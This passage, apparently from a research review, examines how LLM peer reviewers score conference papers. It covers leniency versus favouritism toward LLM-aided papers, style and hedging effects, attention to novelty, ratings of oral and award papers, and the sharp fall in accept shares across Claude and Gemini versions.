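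The sample is also unrepresentative. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps tends to select cases where the reviewer made a random error in the LLM-written paper's favor, so even an unbiased reviewer would appear to overrate LLM-written papers. On the other hand, Li and colleagues removed figures and appendices from the human-written papers to disguise them, which may have made those papers less convincing. Of the 13 annotators, 6 had never reviewed a paper before, and 3 were co-authors of the study.

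The check is still useful because these were the pairs where the LLM reviewer's preference was strongest. If LLM-written papers had scored higher because they were better, the annotators should have preferred them here, and they didn't. There are at least two other explanations. LLM reviewers may give higher scores to writing in an LLM's style, or they may score all weak papers too high, which would help LLM-written papers if a larger share of them are weak.

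### Favoritism or leniency?

A reviewer who is lenient toward weak papers can seem to favor LLM-written ones if more of those are weak. For example, a reviewer might add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to good ones, without knowing who wrote them. If 60% of LLM-written papers and 30% of the others are weak, the LLM-written papers gain 0.30 points on average and the others gain 0.15. Someone comparing these averages would find that the reviewer was 0.15 points more generous to LLM-written papers.

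In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for this effect in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text an LLM had written, and called a text "LLM-aided" if that share exceeded 15%. An LLM-aided paper is usually not the work of an autonomous system, and its authors may have done all the research themselves and used a chatbot to edit the text. A person was still responsible for the score in an LLM-aided review.

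At ICLR 2024 and 2025, the average ratings were:

| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

LLM-aided reviews gave higher ratings to both groups of papers, with an extra 0.38 points for LLM-aided papers. Adjusting for research area made no real difference. But reviewers who used LLMs may have received different papers from reviewers who didn't. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of review on the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both. The extra amount fell to about 0.10 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

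To test for leniency, researchers set aside one human review of each paper and used its rating as a measure of quality. When that rating was 3 or lower, LLM-aided reviews scored the paper about 0.4–0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews. For better papers, the gap disappeared. LLM-aided papers made up 6.2% of the low-rated group and 2.2% of the group rated 8 or higher, so they benefited more often from the leniency. Among accepted papers, there was no significant extra leniency at ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML.

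Sharma and colleagues conclude that the apparent favoritism is mostly leniency toward weak papers. This is the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't account for all the results. When they compared different papers with similar quality ratings, LLM-aided reviews still rated LLM-aided papers of middling quality about 0.5 points more generously. That effect disappeared when they compared reviews of the same paper, but each quality group then contained only 29 to 173 LLM-aided papers, so they could have missed a moderate preference.

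The researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews without human involvement. For a sample of ICLR 2025 submissions, its ratings exceeded the human ratings by 1.62 points for human papers and 2.25 points for LLM-aided papers. This 0.63-point difference could arise without favoritism, because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer who gave every paper the same score would exceed the human ratings most for whichever group people had rated lowest. In the combined data, human reviewers rated LLM-aided papers about 1 point lower than the others, so a constant score would have produced an even larger difference than GPT-4o's. Among accepted papers, where human ratings of the two groups are similar, GPT-4o did not favor LLM-aided papers.

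NeurIPS 2025 reviewers scored papers for originality on a scale from 1 to 4. Human papers averaged 2.78 in human reviews and 2.84 in LLM-aided reviews, while LLM-aided papers averaged 2.63 and 2.81. LLM-aided reviews therefore scored human papers 0.06 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-aided papers 0.18 points higher. The 0.12-point gap between those differences is small, and the 2.81 average comes from only 111 reviews, so the gap could be due to chance. Quality and significance scores followed the same pattern, so the reviewers don't seem to have been especially generous about originality. Nearly all of these papers had been accepted, so the scores don't show how weak papers are rated.

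### The same paper in different words

The best way to test for a preference in style is to change a paper's wording without changing the research. Li and colleagues had an LLM polish the human-written papers in their simulation, one paragraph at a time. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase nearly as large as the original gap between human-written and LLM-written papers.

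A larger test doesn't support the claim that LLM reviewers generally prefer machine-written prose. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways: in English typical of native speakers, in English typical of non-native speakers, with more confident wording, and with less confident wording. It was told to keep the content, structure and length the same and to introduce no grammatical errors. Six LLM reviewers then scored every version from 1 to 10.

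Native and non-native versions got almost identical scores. Confidence mattered more. All six reviewers gave the confident version a higher average score than the hesitant one, with differences ranging from 0.1 points for GPT-5.5 to 0.8 for GLM-4.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hesitant version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it accepted 21% of papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their hesitant one.

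Leniency toward weak papers can't explain this, because the two versions described the same research. The preference also appeared among both accepted and rejected papers, although for Gemini 3.5 Flash it wasn't statistically significant among the rejected ones. The reviewers didn't score novelty, but all six rated significance, the nearest substitute, higher in the confident versions.

The reviewers mainly marked down hesitant writing. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges (such as "appears to") per thousand words. The confident versions contained 0.8 and the hesitant ones 13.6, so only the hesitant versions were far from normal academic writing. In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, all three gave lower scores when hedges were added to the confident versions. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" significantly lowered only Claude's scores.

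Some of the penalty may be reasonable, since "appears to reduce errors" is a weaker claim than "reduces errors." Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to keep the strength of each claim constant, and in automated checks the versions stayed close to the originals. But the hesitant versions scored lowest on factual consistency, and removing the hedges only partly closed the gap.

LLM reviewers did not consistently score Claude's rewrites above the original papers, as they would have if they simply liked text written by LLMs. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly higher, by about 0.1 points each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the originals 4.68 and the confident versions 4.58, even though a model from its own family wrote the confident versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the originals 5.29 and none of the four rewrites more than about 4.7.

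These results are hard to reconcile with the gain from polishing in *LLM-REVal*. That study used older models, and its polishing may have improved the papers in ways that Claude's rewriting rules didn't allow. The newer study deserves more weight because it is larger and changed specific features of the writing. It suggests that style alone would give most machine-written papers little advantage, because human-written papers already contain so little hedging.

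Neither rewriting experiment covers faults that a paper's text hides. The LLM-written papers in *LLM-REVal* reported experiments that were never run, and most still scored high enough for acceptance. Liu and colleagues cite two studies with similar results. In one, LLM reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that other LLMs had fabricated. In the other, an auditor looking for hidden flaws in machine-written research was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone, and 81.5% with the records of how the system had produced it.

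## Do LLM reviewers pay attention to novelty when they review papers?

LLM reviewers often praise a paper's novelty but seldom criticize it. In the clearest test, experts criticized the novelty of nearly half of a set of rejected papers, and the best model criticized novelty in only about a tenth of the papers that experts had faulted for it. The models in that test are about two years old. Newer studies measure attention to novelty in other ways, so they are only weak evidence of whether the gap has closed.

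In the previous two sections, researchers mostly asked models for scores. Here they ask for a review and then look at what it discusses.

### What experts criticized and models didn't

*Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives every strength and weakness in a review two labels. The *target* is the part of the work the comment is about, such as the problem, method, experiments or prior research. The *aspect* is the quality the comment judges: novelty, impact, validity (whether the work is sound and complete) or clarity. For example, "the method is a small extension of earlier work" has the method as its target and novelty as its aspect. "The method lacks a justification" has the same target, but its aspect is validity.

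The detailed results appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*. The experts' points came from the area chairs' final summaries of 676 rejected ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2024, with details added from the individual reviews. There were about 1,200 strengths and 2,400 weaknesses. Two of the researchers labeled 327 points by hand, and an LLM labeled the rest. The LLM's labels agreed well with theirs (about 0.85 for both kinds of label).

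Eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, then reviewed the same papers. The prompt was to write a critical review for a top AI conference, with a summary, strengths, weaknesses and a recommendation. It didn't mention novelty, so any comments on novelty were unprompted.

The main measure was recall, which is how often the model raised an aspect in papers where experts raised it too.

| Aspect | Recall for weaknesses, eight models | Recall for strengths, eight models |
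|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1–11% | 76–96% |
| Impact | 38–63% | 32–90% |
| Clarity | 18–75% | 9–51% |
| Validity | 99–100% | 97–99% |

Based on the published percentages, experts criticized the novelty of about 310 papers, o1 criticized the novelty of about 51, and Llama 3.1 405B did so for only about 3. The experts also criticized the novelty of about 33 of o1's 51 papers, or 65%. They did so for 46% of all the papers, so o1's choices matched theirs more often than chance would predict.

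The near-perfect figures for validity are weak evidence that the models can spot validity problems, because experts found one in about 91% of these papers and the models listed one for almost every paper. A program that wrote "the experiments should be more thorough" in every review would have a recall of 100%. Shin and colleagues also compared only the labels, so a match doesn't mean that the model and the experts found the same problem.

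The same caution applies to praise. The models praised the novelty of most papers, and in about half of those cases the experts' summary didn't list novelty as a strength. Because the models give this praise so often, a reader would learn little from it about any one paper.

### Would one human reviewer have done better?

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each model wrote one review, while the area chair's summary draws on several. A single human reviewer would also miss some of the points in that summary.

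If each novelty criticism in the summary came from at least one of the paper's three to five reviewers, a randomly chosen reviewer would have raised it at least 20–33% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since more than one reviewer sometimes raises the same criticism. The best model's 11% is well below this minimum. That minimum would be too high, though, if area chairs often added novelty criticisms of their own.

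The labeling could also have missed some of the models' criticism of novelty. Each point received only one aspect label, and the instructions counted an incomplete survey of earlier work as a validity problem. A request to compare a method with a close predecessor might therefore not have been counted as a comment on novelty. But the models also seldom criticized a paper's treatment of prior research, doing so in only 4–14% of the cases where experts did.

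Models that reason at length before answering did better than comparable models that don't. DeepSeek-R1's recall for novelty criticism was 7%, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-V3, and o1's was 11%, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. All eight models had the same blind spot, as Shin and colleagues emphasize, but these differences suggest that it isn't a fixed property of LLMs.

### Shares of praise and criticism

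*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with a newer model, found a different pattern. It had GPT-5-mini review 991 ICLR 2023 papers and 450 NeurIPS 2022 papers. The prompt told the model to be critical but did not specify what the strengths and weaknesses should cover.

Zhu and colleagues didn't start with a fixed list of topics. An LLM shortened each point to a label of up to five words, and software sorted the labels into 80 clusters by meaning. Two researchers then grouped the clusters into eight themes. Four of them show the main differences:

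| Theme | Human strengths | GPT-5-mini strengths | Human weaknesses | GPT-5-mini weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of study design | 29% | 17% | under 5% | under 5% |
| Presentation clarity | 15% | 5% | 24% | 5% |
| Technical implementation | 11% | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| Rigor of experiments | 29% | 40% | not stated | not stated |

In this study, the model devoted a smaller share of its praise to novelty than people did, and neither criticized novelty often. This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which the models almost always praised novelty and experts criticized it in nearly half of the papers.

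The results on praise are compatible because the two studies counted different things. If a model lists six strengths for every paper and one of them is always novelty, it praises the novelty of 100% of papers, but only 17% of its praise is about novelty.

The two studies' results on human criticism are harder to reconcile. Experts in the first study listed roughly 2,400 weaknesses, and about 310 papers had at least one that concerned novelty, so novelty must have accounted for at least about 13% of the weaknesses. Part of the difference is probably because the first study used only rejected papers, while more than half of the papers in the second had been accepted. Area chairs' summaries also concentrate on the objections that decided the outcome, whereas individual reviews contain many minor complaints.

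The way the themes are defined may also explain some of this. Zhu and colleagues put "missing related work" under presentation clarity, but a reviewer who asks for missing references may be questioning whether the paper is new. Some of the human criticism counted under clarity could therefore be about novelty.

About two-thirds of the papers came from ICLR, whose 2023 review form asked human reviewers to score technical and empirical novelty. That reminder, which the model may not have had, could also have encouraged them to write about novelty.

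### When the prompt names novelty

The follow-up study, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), tested more models, having 12 of them review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini, released in July 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the first half of 2026. Instead of the open-ended prompt, the study used one that told the models to assess novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, reproducibility and "others", and to tag each point with one of these categories.

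The largest differences from human criticism were now in clarity and reproducibility, rather than novelty. Nearly all the models devoted less of their criticism to clarity than people did, by up to 20 percentage points. Several devoted more to reproducibility, often because the authors hadn't provided their code or data.

Naming a topic in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will give it the same weight as a human reviewer. This prompt asked about clarity as well as novelty, but the clarity gap remained. GPT-5-mini devoted 19 percentage points less of its criticism to clarity than people did in the open-ended study, and 20 points less with this prompt.

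The models still differed from people in how they praised novelty. Li and colleagues separated originality of the problem from originality of the method. Llama 3.3 70B's share of praise for the problem's originality was 21 percentage points higher than the human share, and its share for the method's originality was 16 points lower. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern, at 18 points higher and 14 points lower. The Gemini models were close to the human share on originality of the problem.

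One possible reason is that authors usually announce a new problem in their introduction, so a model can repeat the claim. But to recognize a new method, the model has to know which methods already exist. The study doesn't test this explanation.

Because LLM reviews are longer, a model that devotes a smaller percentage of its review to novelty could still write more about it than a person does. The human reviews averaged 155 words, and the models' averages ranged from 194 to 516.

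*NovBench*, with its 1,684 pairs of papers and reviews, also names novelty in its prompt.

### Reviews that people wrote with LLM help

Many human reviewers now use an LLM for part of the work. In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in 188,198 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews from 2016 to 2025. A trained classifier labeled the sentences by aspect, including originality, soundness, clarity and summary.

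Reviewers hadn't said whether they used an LLM, so the researchers had to infer it from the text. They first set aside every review that contained no words from a list of LLM favorites. For the rest, they used a statistical model that compares the wording with reference texts by experts and by LLMs. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a text *x* under the experts' patterns and *Q*(*x*) its probability under the LLMs' patterns, the model looks for the value of α that maximizes the sum, over all the texts, of

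log((1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*))

The result, α, estimates what share of the material came from an LLM. The method works best on large collections, where mistakes about single texts can cancel out, and is much less certain for one review. It also can't distinguish a reviewer who asked an LLM to judge the paper from one who asked it to correct their English.

The method flagged 9,775 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, about 15% of the total, and 5,884 from NeurIPS 2023 and 2024, about 18%. Wu and colleagues compared them with equal numbers of reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, which people wrote before ChatGPT came out.

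In the flagged ICLR reviews, a considerably smaller share of the comments addressed originality, and a larger share were summary. In the flagged NeurIPS reviews, comments on originality were only slightly less common. Wu and colleagues suggest that the conferences differ because nearly all the public NeurIPS reviews are of accepted papers.

The comparison can't show that LLMs made reviewers neglect originality, because the flagged reviews also came from later years. ICLR dropped its two novelty scores from the review form after 2023, and the comparison divides the reviews at the same point. Reviewers who no longer had to score novelty may have written less about it, with or without an LLM. This would also help explain why the change was so much larger at ICLR.

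The share of a review that discusses novelty also depends on the length of the rest of the review. If an LLM adds three sentences of summary, that share falls even if its comments on novelty are unchanged.

A better test would compare flagged and unflagged reviews of the same paper, as Sharma, Joachims and Dean did for ratings. This would keep the paper, the year and the review form constant, although reviewers who use LLMs might still differ from those who don't.

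Wu and colleagues also checked whether flagged reviews gave higher scores when they mentioned originality more often. The correlations were 0.01 at ICLR and 0.02 at NeurIPS. But the count included both praise and criticism, which should push scores in opposite directions, so originality could have mattered a lot to these reviewers without producing a correlation.

### Are the claims about novelty supported?

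A reviewer can mention novelty often and still be wrong about it. Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested whether earlier papers support what reviewers say. They compared human reviews with reviews from five automated systems on 600 papers, 200 each from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025.

An LLM extracted the statements about novelty from each review. The researchers then searched Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for related earlier work. In another call, an LLM rated how well each earlier paper supported each statement, from −2 (contradicted) to 2 (fully supported). The final score combines the ratings for the three most relevant papers and runs from 0 to 1.

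| Reviewer | Support for novelty claims | Share of claims calling the work novel |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-E | 0.85 | 83% |
| TreeReview | 0.81 | not stated |
| Human reviewers | 0.80 | 62% |
| Reviewer2 | 0.80 | not stated |
| CycleReviewer | 0.79 | not stated |
| DeepReview | 0.77 | 41% |

SEA-E, a model trained on standardized human reviews, scored highest, and the researchers recommend it for checking novelty claims. But it also called the work novel most often, and the scoring favors positive claims. A reviewer's claim that a method is new counts as supported if the search finds nothing similar, while a claim that it isn't new needs the search to find the specific earlier paper. Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues confirm that positive claims got stronger support in both human and automated reviews.

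This could account for most of the differences in the table. Suppose claims that a paper is novel score 1 point higher than other claims on the scale from −2 to 2, whoever makes them. On the final scale, SEA-E would then score 0.05 higher than the human reviewers and DeepReview 0.05 lower, even if all three were equally careful. The actual gaps were 0.05 and 0.03.

The LLM that did the scoring was also a weak substitute for an expert. Experienced researchers scored claims from 25 of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement with the LLM was only 0.33. On about a quarter of the claims, their scores differed from the LLM's by at least 2 points on the five-point scale.

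*PRISM* is more informative about how willing reviewers are to question novelty. It includes DeepReview, which a separate team designed to imitate an expert's slow reasoning. Of DeepReview's claims, 21% were that the work was not novel, and another 35% left its novelty unclear, so an automated reviewer doesn't have to call everything novel. But the support score can't show whether a reviewer raises novelty often enough, because it depends only on the claims a review contains. A review with one well-supported remark would score higher than one with five remarks of mixed quality.

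Human reviewers' novelty claims scored 0.05 higher on support for accepted papers than for rejected ones. None of the automated systems showed a significant difference. Part of the human difference is circular, since these reviews helped decide which papers were accepted. The difference may also come from reviewers calling accepted papers novel more often, which the scoring rewards. Still, the result suggests that the human comments varied with the paper in a way the systems' comments didn't.

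### Has the gap narrowed?

There are some signs of progress. Reasoning models criticized novelty more often than comparable models in the first study, and DeepReview questions it fairly often. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came closer than most other models to the way people distribute their comments across topics. But Qwen3.5-9B was among the furthest from the human pattern, even though it was released in March 2026.

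None of these results shows that current models, when simply asked for a review, criticize novelty as often as experts do. The models with the most human-like balance were told to consider novelty, and DeepReview is a specialized system. GPT-5-mini is the newest model here that reviewed papers without such instructions, but that study's measure detected little criticism of novelty even in human reviews.

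Repeating the first study would answer this question with fairly little work, because its prompt, labels and expert reviews already exist. A new version should add rejected papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, since a model trained on the public reviews might repeat the experts' objections from memory. It should also measure how often a single human reviewer raises the points in the area chair's summary, to provide a proper human baseline.

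### Should LLM reviewers leave novelty to people?

Zhu and colleagues argue that LLMs should assist with technical checks while people judge novelty and significance. There is a good case for this, because LLMs can check every paper for missing comparisons or unclear assumptions, but their novelty scores have correlated only weakly with experts' scores. A confident but mistaken claim that someone has already published the idea could harm an author more than no comment on novelty.

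Using an LLM reviewer that pays little attention to novelty is easiest to defend when its review supplements human ones. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, every submission received both AI and human reviews, so the human reviewers could still object that the work wasn't new. If an LLM is the only reviewer, as in systems that generate research and then evaluate it automatically, nobody else will notice that the review neglected novelty.

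The models in the first study praised the novelty of most papers and almost never questioned it, even though human reviewers were there to judge it. An area chair could reasonably take such praise as support for a paper's originality, but the model would have written much the same about a paper that repeated earlier work, so it would have been better to leave novelty out of the review.

Leaving novelty to human reviewers would require the LLM to omit praise for it as well as criticism, or to list the closest earlier papers and let a person decide how much the new one adds. The human reviewers would also need to know that judging novelty was their job. The ICLR data suggest but can't establish that people who use LLMs write less about originality. If they do, neither the LLM nor the human reviewer might end up assessing it.

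## Do LLM reviewers score the most original papers too low?

Nobody has shown directly that LLM reviewers mark papers down for being original. They often give outstanding papers mediocre scores, but mainly because they give nearly every paper a similar score. Several recent models are also so strict that they give many prize-winning papers scores in the reject range. They are considerably better at ranking papers than at rating them.

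There is little direct evidence because hardly any dataset records how original a paper is. Most studies instead look at papers that a conference chose for a talk or an award. Some use an even looser proxy for originality. In *LLM-REVal*, for example, Li and colleagues found that people saw value in human-written papers that LLM reviewers kept scoring low.

### What orals and awards leave out

A paper can be selected for an oral presentation because it reports a careful experiment or a useful dataset, even if its ideas aren't very new. The NeurIPS 2021 experiment suggested that the selection is also partly subjective. Orals exclude original papers that reviewers underrated. If reviewers mark down very novel work, as evaluators seem to have done in the medical-school grant competition, some of the most original papers will be among the rejected papers. An LLM that also underrated them would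 appear to agree with the experts.

Originality can also differ from lasting influence. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses an LLM to rate ICLR papers for "disruption", which means causing researchers to abandon earlier directions. Its prompt includes a note that a novel paper may still extend an existing line of work.

Akella and colleagues compared review scores with a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the work it built on. The correlation was −0.09 for human scores and −0.21 for those of gpt-oss-120b, the model with the strongest negative correlation. The model seems to penalize disruptive work more than people do, although its correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in its scores. The index also depends on citations made after publication, which no reviewer could have known about.

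### Experiments that change the novelty

The best way to test for a penalty on originality is to change how novel something is and see how its score changes. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) did this with sets of research questions. Each set began with a question that a published paper answers. Zyskind then changed one core part of the question, such as the method or the outcome, changed two parts, or moved the question to a distant field. Zyskind kept a changed question only if searches found no paper that answered it.

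When the models could see the closest paper, they gave the changed questions higher novelty grades than the originals, which is the opposite of penalizing novelty. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-6 Astra gave the original questions an average of 1.10 and versions with one or two changed parts 2.55. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that only shared the topic, the average for the changed questions rose to 3.27.

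However, the original questions got 3.42 when the paper that answered them was missing from the list. The grades therefore reflected how far a question was from the papers supplied, whether or not it was new. With only topical papers on the list, six models' grades barely distinguished answered questions from unanswered ones (AUC 52%). When Zyskind asked the same models directly whether anyone had studied the question, the AUC was 84%.

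Models can also understate novelty in their wording. Zyskind tested six models on 40 questions from highly rated papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. Its ordinary answers made this clear for only 8%, and usually described earlier work as having covered most of the question. All six models had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between their yes-or-no answers and their ordinary ones.

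This habit probably hurts modest extensions more than radical ideas, which have fewer close predecessors. In a test with the changed questions, removing the closest earlier paper cut the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%. The experiment used short questions, though, and AI models labeled the answers. Nobody seems to have varied the novelty of a full paper in the same way.

Some studies instead vary the claim of novelty. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o exaggerate the novelty claims in 508 accepted ICLR papers. GPT-4o's review scores fell by only 0.03 on a four-point scale for contribution and 0.04 on a ten-point scale overall.

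*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 mini gave higher originality scores to abstracts containing common novelty phrases. In 30 of 34 subject areas, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigor. But researchers with original work have more reason to use such phrases, so the phrases may not have caused the higher scores.

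### Which papers do models pick?

An older experiment suggests that models choose more conventional topics than people do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had GPT-4o mini compare millions of pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions. They ranked the papers from these choices and assigned the top ones the same numbers of talks, spotlights and posters as the conference had. They then measured how much each abstract differed in meaning from the most similar abstract at the same conference. The model's top papers differed less from their closest match than the top papers people chose.

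This measures how unusual a paper's subject is, but a paper on a popular subject can still contain an original idea. The model also favored applied work over theory. It accepted 56% of robotics papers, while the conference accepted 32%, but only 12% of learning theory papers, while the conference accepted 50%. The result could therefore arise because the model and the conference favor different subjects, even if the model doesn't penalize new ideas.

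The same data show no sign that the model turned against the best papers. It rejected 41 of the 86 papers that the conference had chosen as orals, which sounds bad, but it accepted a larger share of orals than of any other group:

| ICLR 2024 decision | Share that GPT-4o mini's ranking accepted |
|---|---|
| Oral | 52% |
| Spotlight | 47% |
| Poster | 39% |
| Reject or withdrawn | 27% |

It also put 6 of the 86 orals among its own 86, when chance would produce about 1.

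In finance, GPT-4o's scores for correctness and clear writing predicted which papers reached top journals, but its scores for originality and significance didn't. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had the model score papers presented at finance meetings in 2024 and checked which ones appeared in the top three finance journals within two years. GPT-5's correctness scores also predicted publication, while its originality and significance scores didn't. But only about 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals, so the study could have missed a moderate link, and the journals don't select for originality alone.

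### Orals, posters and rejected papers

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) has the clearest comparison of the scores current models give to orals, posters and rejected papers. It uses 100 of each from ICLR 2026, matched by topic so that a model scoring certain subjects higher couldn't distort the result. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed all 300 papers without web access, using the same instructions and the conference's own scale.

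| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones. None rated orals significantly higher than posters, whereas people rated orals clearly higher. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers and posters ratings close to those people gave, but rated orals significantly lower than people did. Gemini rated all three groups higher than people did, and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8.

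The comparison favors the human reviewers because their ratings helped area chairs decide which papers became orals. A paper that happened to get generous reviewers was more likely to be chosen, so the human average for orals is partly due to luck. A new panel of human reviewers would probably also rate the orals lower than the first panel did, and separate them less clearly from the posters. The study doesn't include such a panel, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the models' and the human reviewers' ratings of orals is due to this luck.

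Small differences were also harder to detect in the models' ratings. Each model gave one rating on a scale with steps of 2, while the human figure is an average of several ratings. The gap between the human medians for orals and posters is 1.17, little more than half a step. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez warn that presentation categories are an imperfect measure of scientific quality, since they also depend on discussion and the number of slots.

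The written criticisms don't suggest that the models objected mainly to limited novelty. Software sorted the criticisms into 14 themes, two of which concerned limited novelty, one in methods for generating data such as images and the other in methods generally. The models criticized weak comparisons with existing methods more often than people did, and computing costs less often.

### Twenty models and two ratings

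*Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, by Jizhou Guo, avoids some of these problems by using papers whose acceptance decisions weren't yet public. In November 2026, Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review 24 submissions to ICLR 2027, with equal numbers of papers that had low, medium and high human ratings. The human reviews were already public, but the models had no web access.

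On ICLR's new scale, 1 is a clear rejection, 2 a weak rejection, 3 a weak acceptance and 4 a clear acceptance. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so less often, in 60 of 72. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers.

Guo then added 24 papers that had won awards at major conferences in 2025 and 2026, and excluded each paper for any model that recognized it. Many of the rest got a 1 or a 2:

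| Model | Award papers rated 1 or 2 | ICLR 2027 submissions rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 20 (90%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 of 20 (80%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6 of 16 (38%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

These figures are surprising for prize-winning work, but all five models were harsher on the ordinary submissions. We would expect the reverse if the models were specifically biased against outstanding papers. The numbers are small, and excluding recognized papers probably removed the most famous winners. New human reviewers might also have rejected some of the award papers, but the study didn't test this.

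Besides using a narrow scale, the GPT models ranked the award papers about the same as ordinary submissions. After each review, the models estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions to the conference. GPT-6.1 Sol's median estimate was 56.5 for both groups, and GPT-6 Astra's was 59 for award papers and 58 for ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon ranked the award papers higher (77 against 58), as did Claude Opus 5.5 by a smaller margin (51 against 45).

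The GPT models' low ratings may have more to do with soundness than originality. These models gave the lowest soundness score in 22–24% of reviews and never gave the highest. The GPT and Gemini models cited lack of novelty as a weakness in at most 21% of reviews.

Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward complained about a lack of novelty 46–83% of the time, which suggests that at least one family of models no longer has the blind spot described in the previous section. The prompt didn't mention novelty by name, although the form asked how much new insight the paper offered. Nobody has checked whether the papers that received these complaints deserved them.

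### The same papers under a newer version

How many papers a model accepts depends heavily on its version. On the same submissions and with the same prompt, Claude's accept share fell from 82% to 12% in seven months:

| Version | Released in 2026 | Accept share | Rank correlation with human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 0.45 |
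| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% | 0.43 |
| Human reviews | – | 31% | – |

The correlations, which use the models' percentile estimates, hardly changed. The accept share also fell on 183 randomly chosen submissions, from 62% under Opus 4.6 to 10% under Opus 5.5, so the fall wasn't due to a small sample. Of these submissions, 95 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. On 60 submissions, the accept share for Google's models fell from 68% under Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% under Gemini 4 Hydrogen. OpenAI's models were strict throughout, with accept shares between 0% and 29% on the main sample.

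To find out where the change came from, Guo separated writing a critique from turning it into a rating. He removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, then had each version rate both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. Across 79 papers, the accept shares were:

| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% |
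| Critique by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the older critique with the newer one lowers the accept share by 28 points in the first column and 42 in the second, or 35 on average. When both versions rated the same critique, the newer version was more generous than the older one, but it was less generous when they could also see the paper. Even then, the newer critiques lowered the accept share.

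Part of the effect came from harsher language. When another model rewrote every critique in neutral wording and GPT-6.1 Sol rated the results, the drop was 24 points instead of 35. The remaining 24 points presumably came from the problems listed. After rewriting, Opus 5.5's critiques contained a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6's. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these points against the papers' text and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's, so the longer lists weren't mostly made up.

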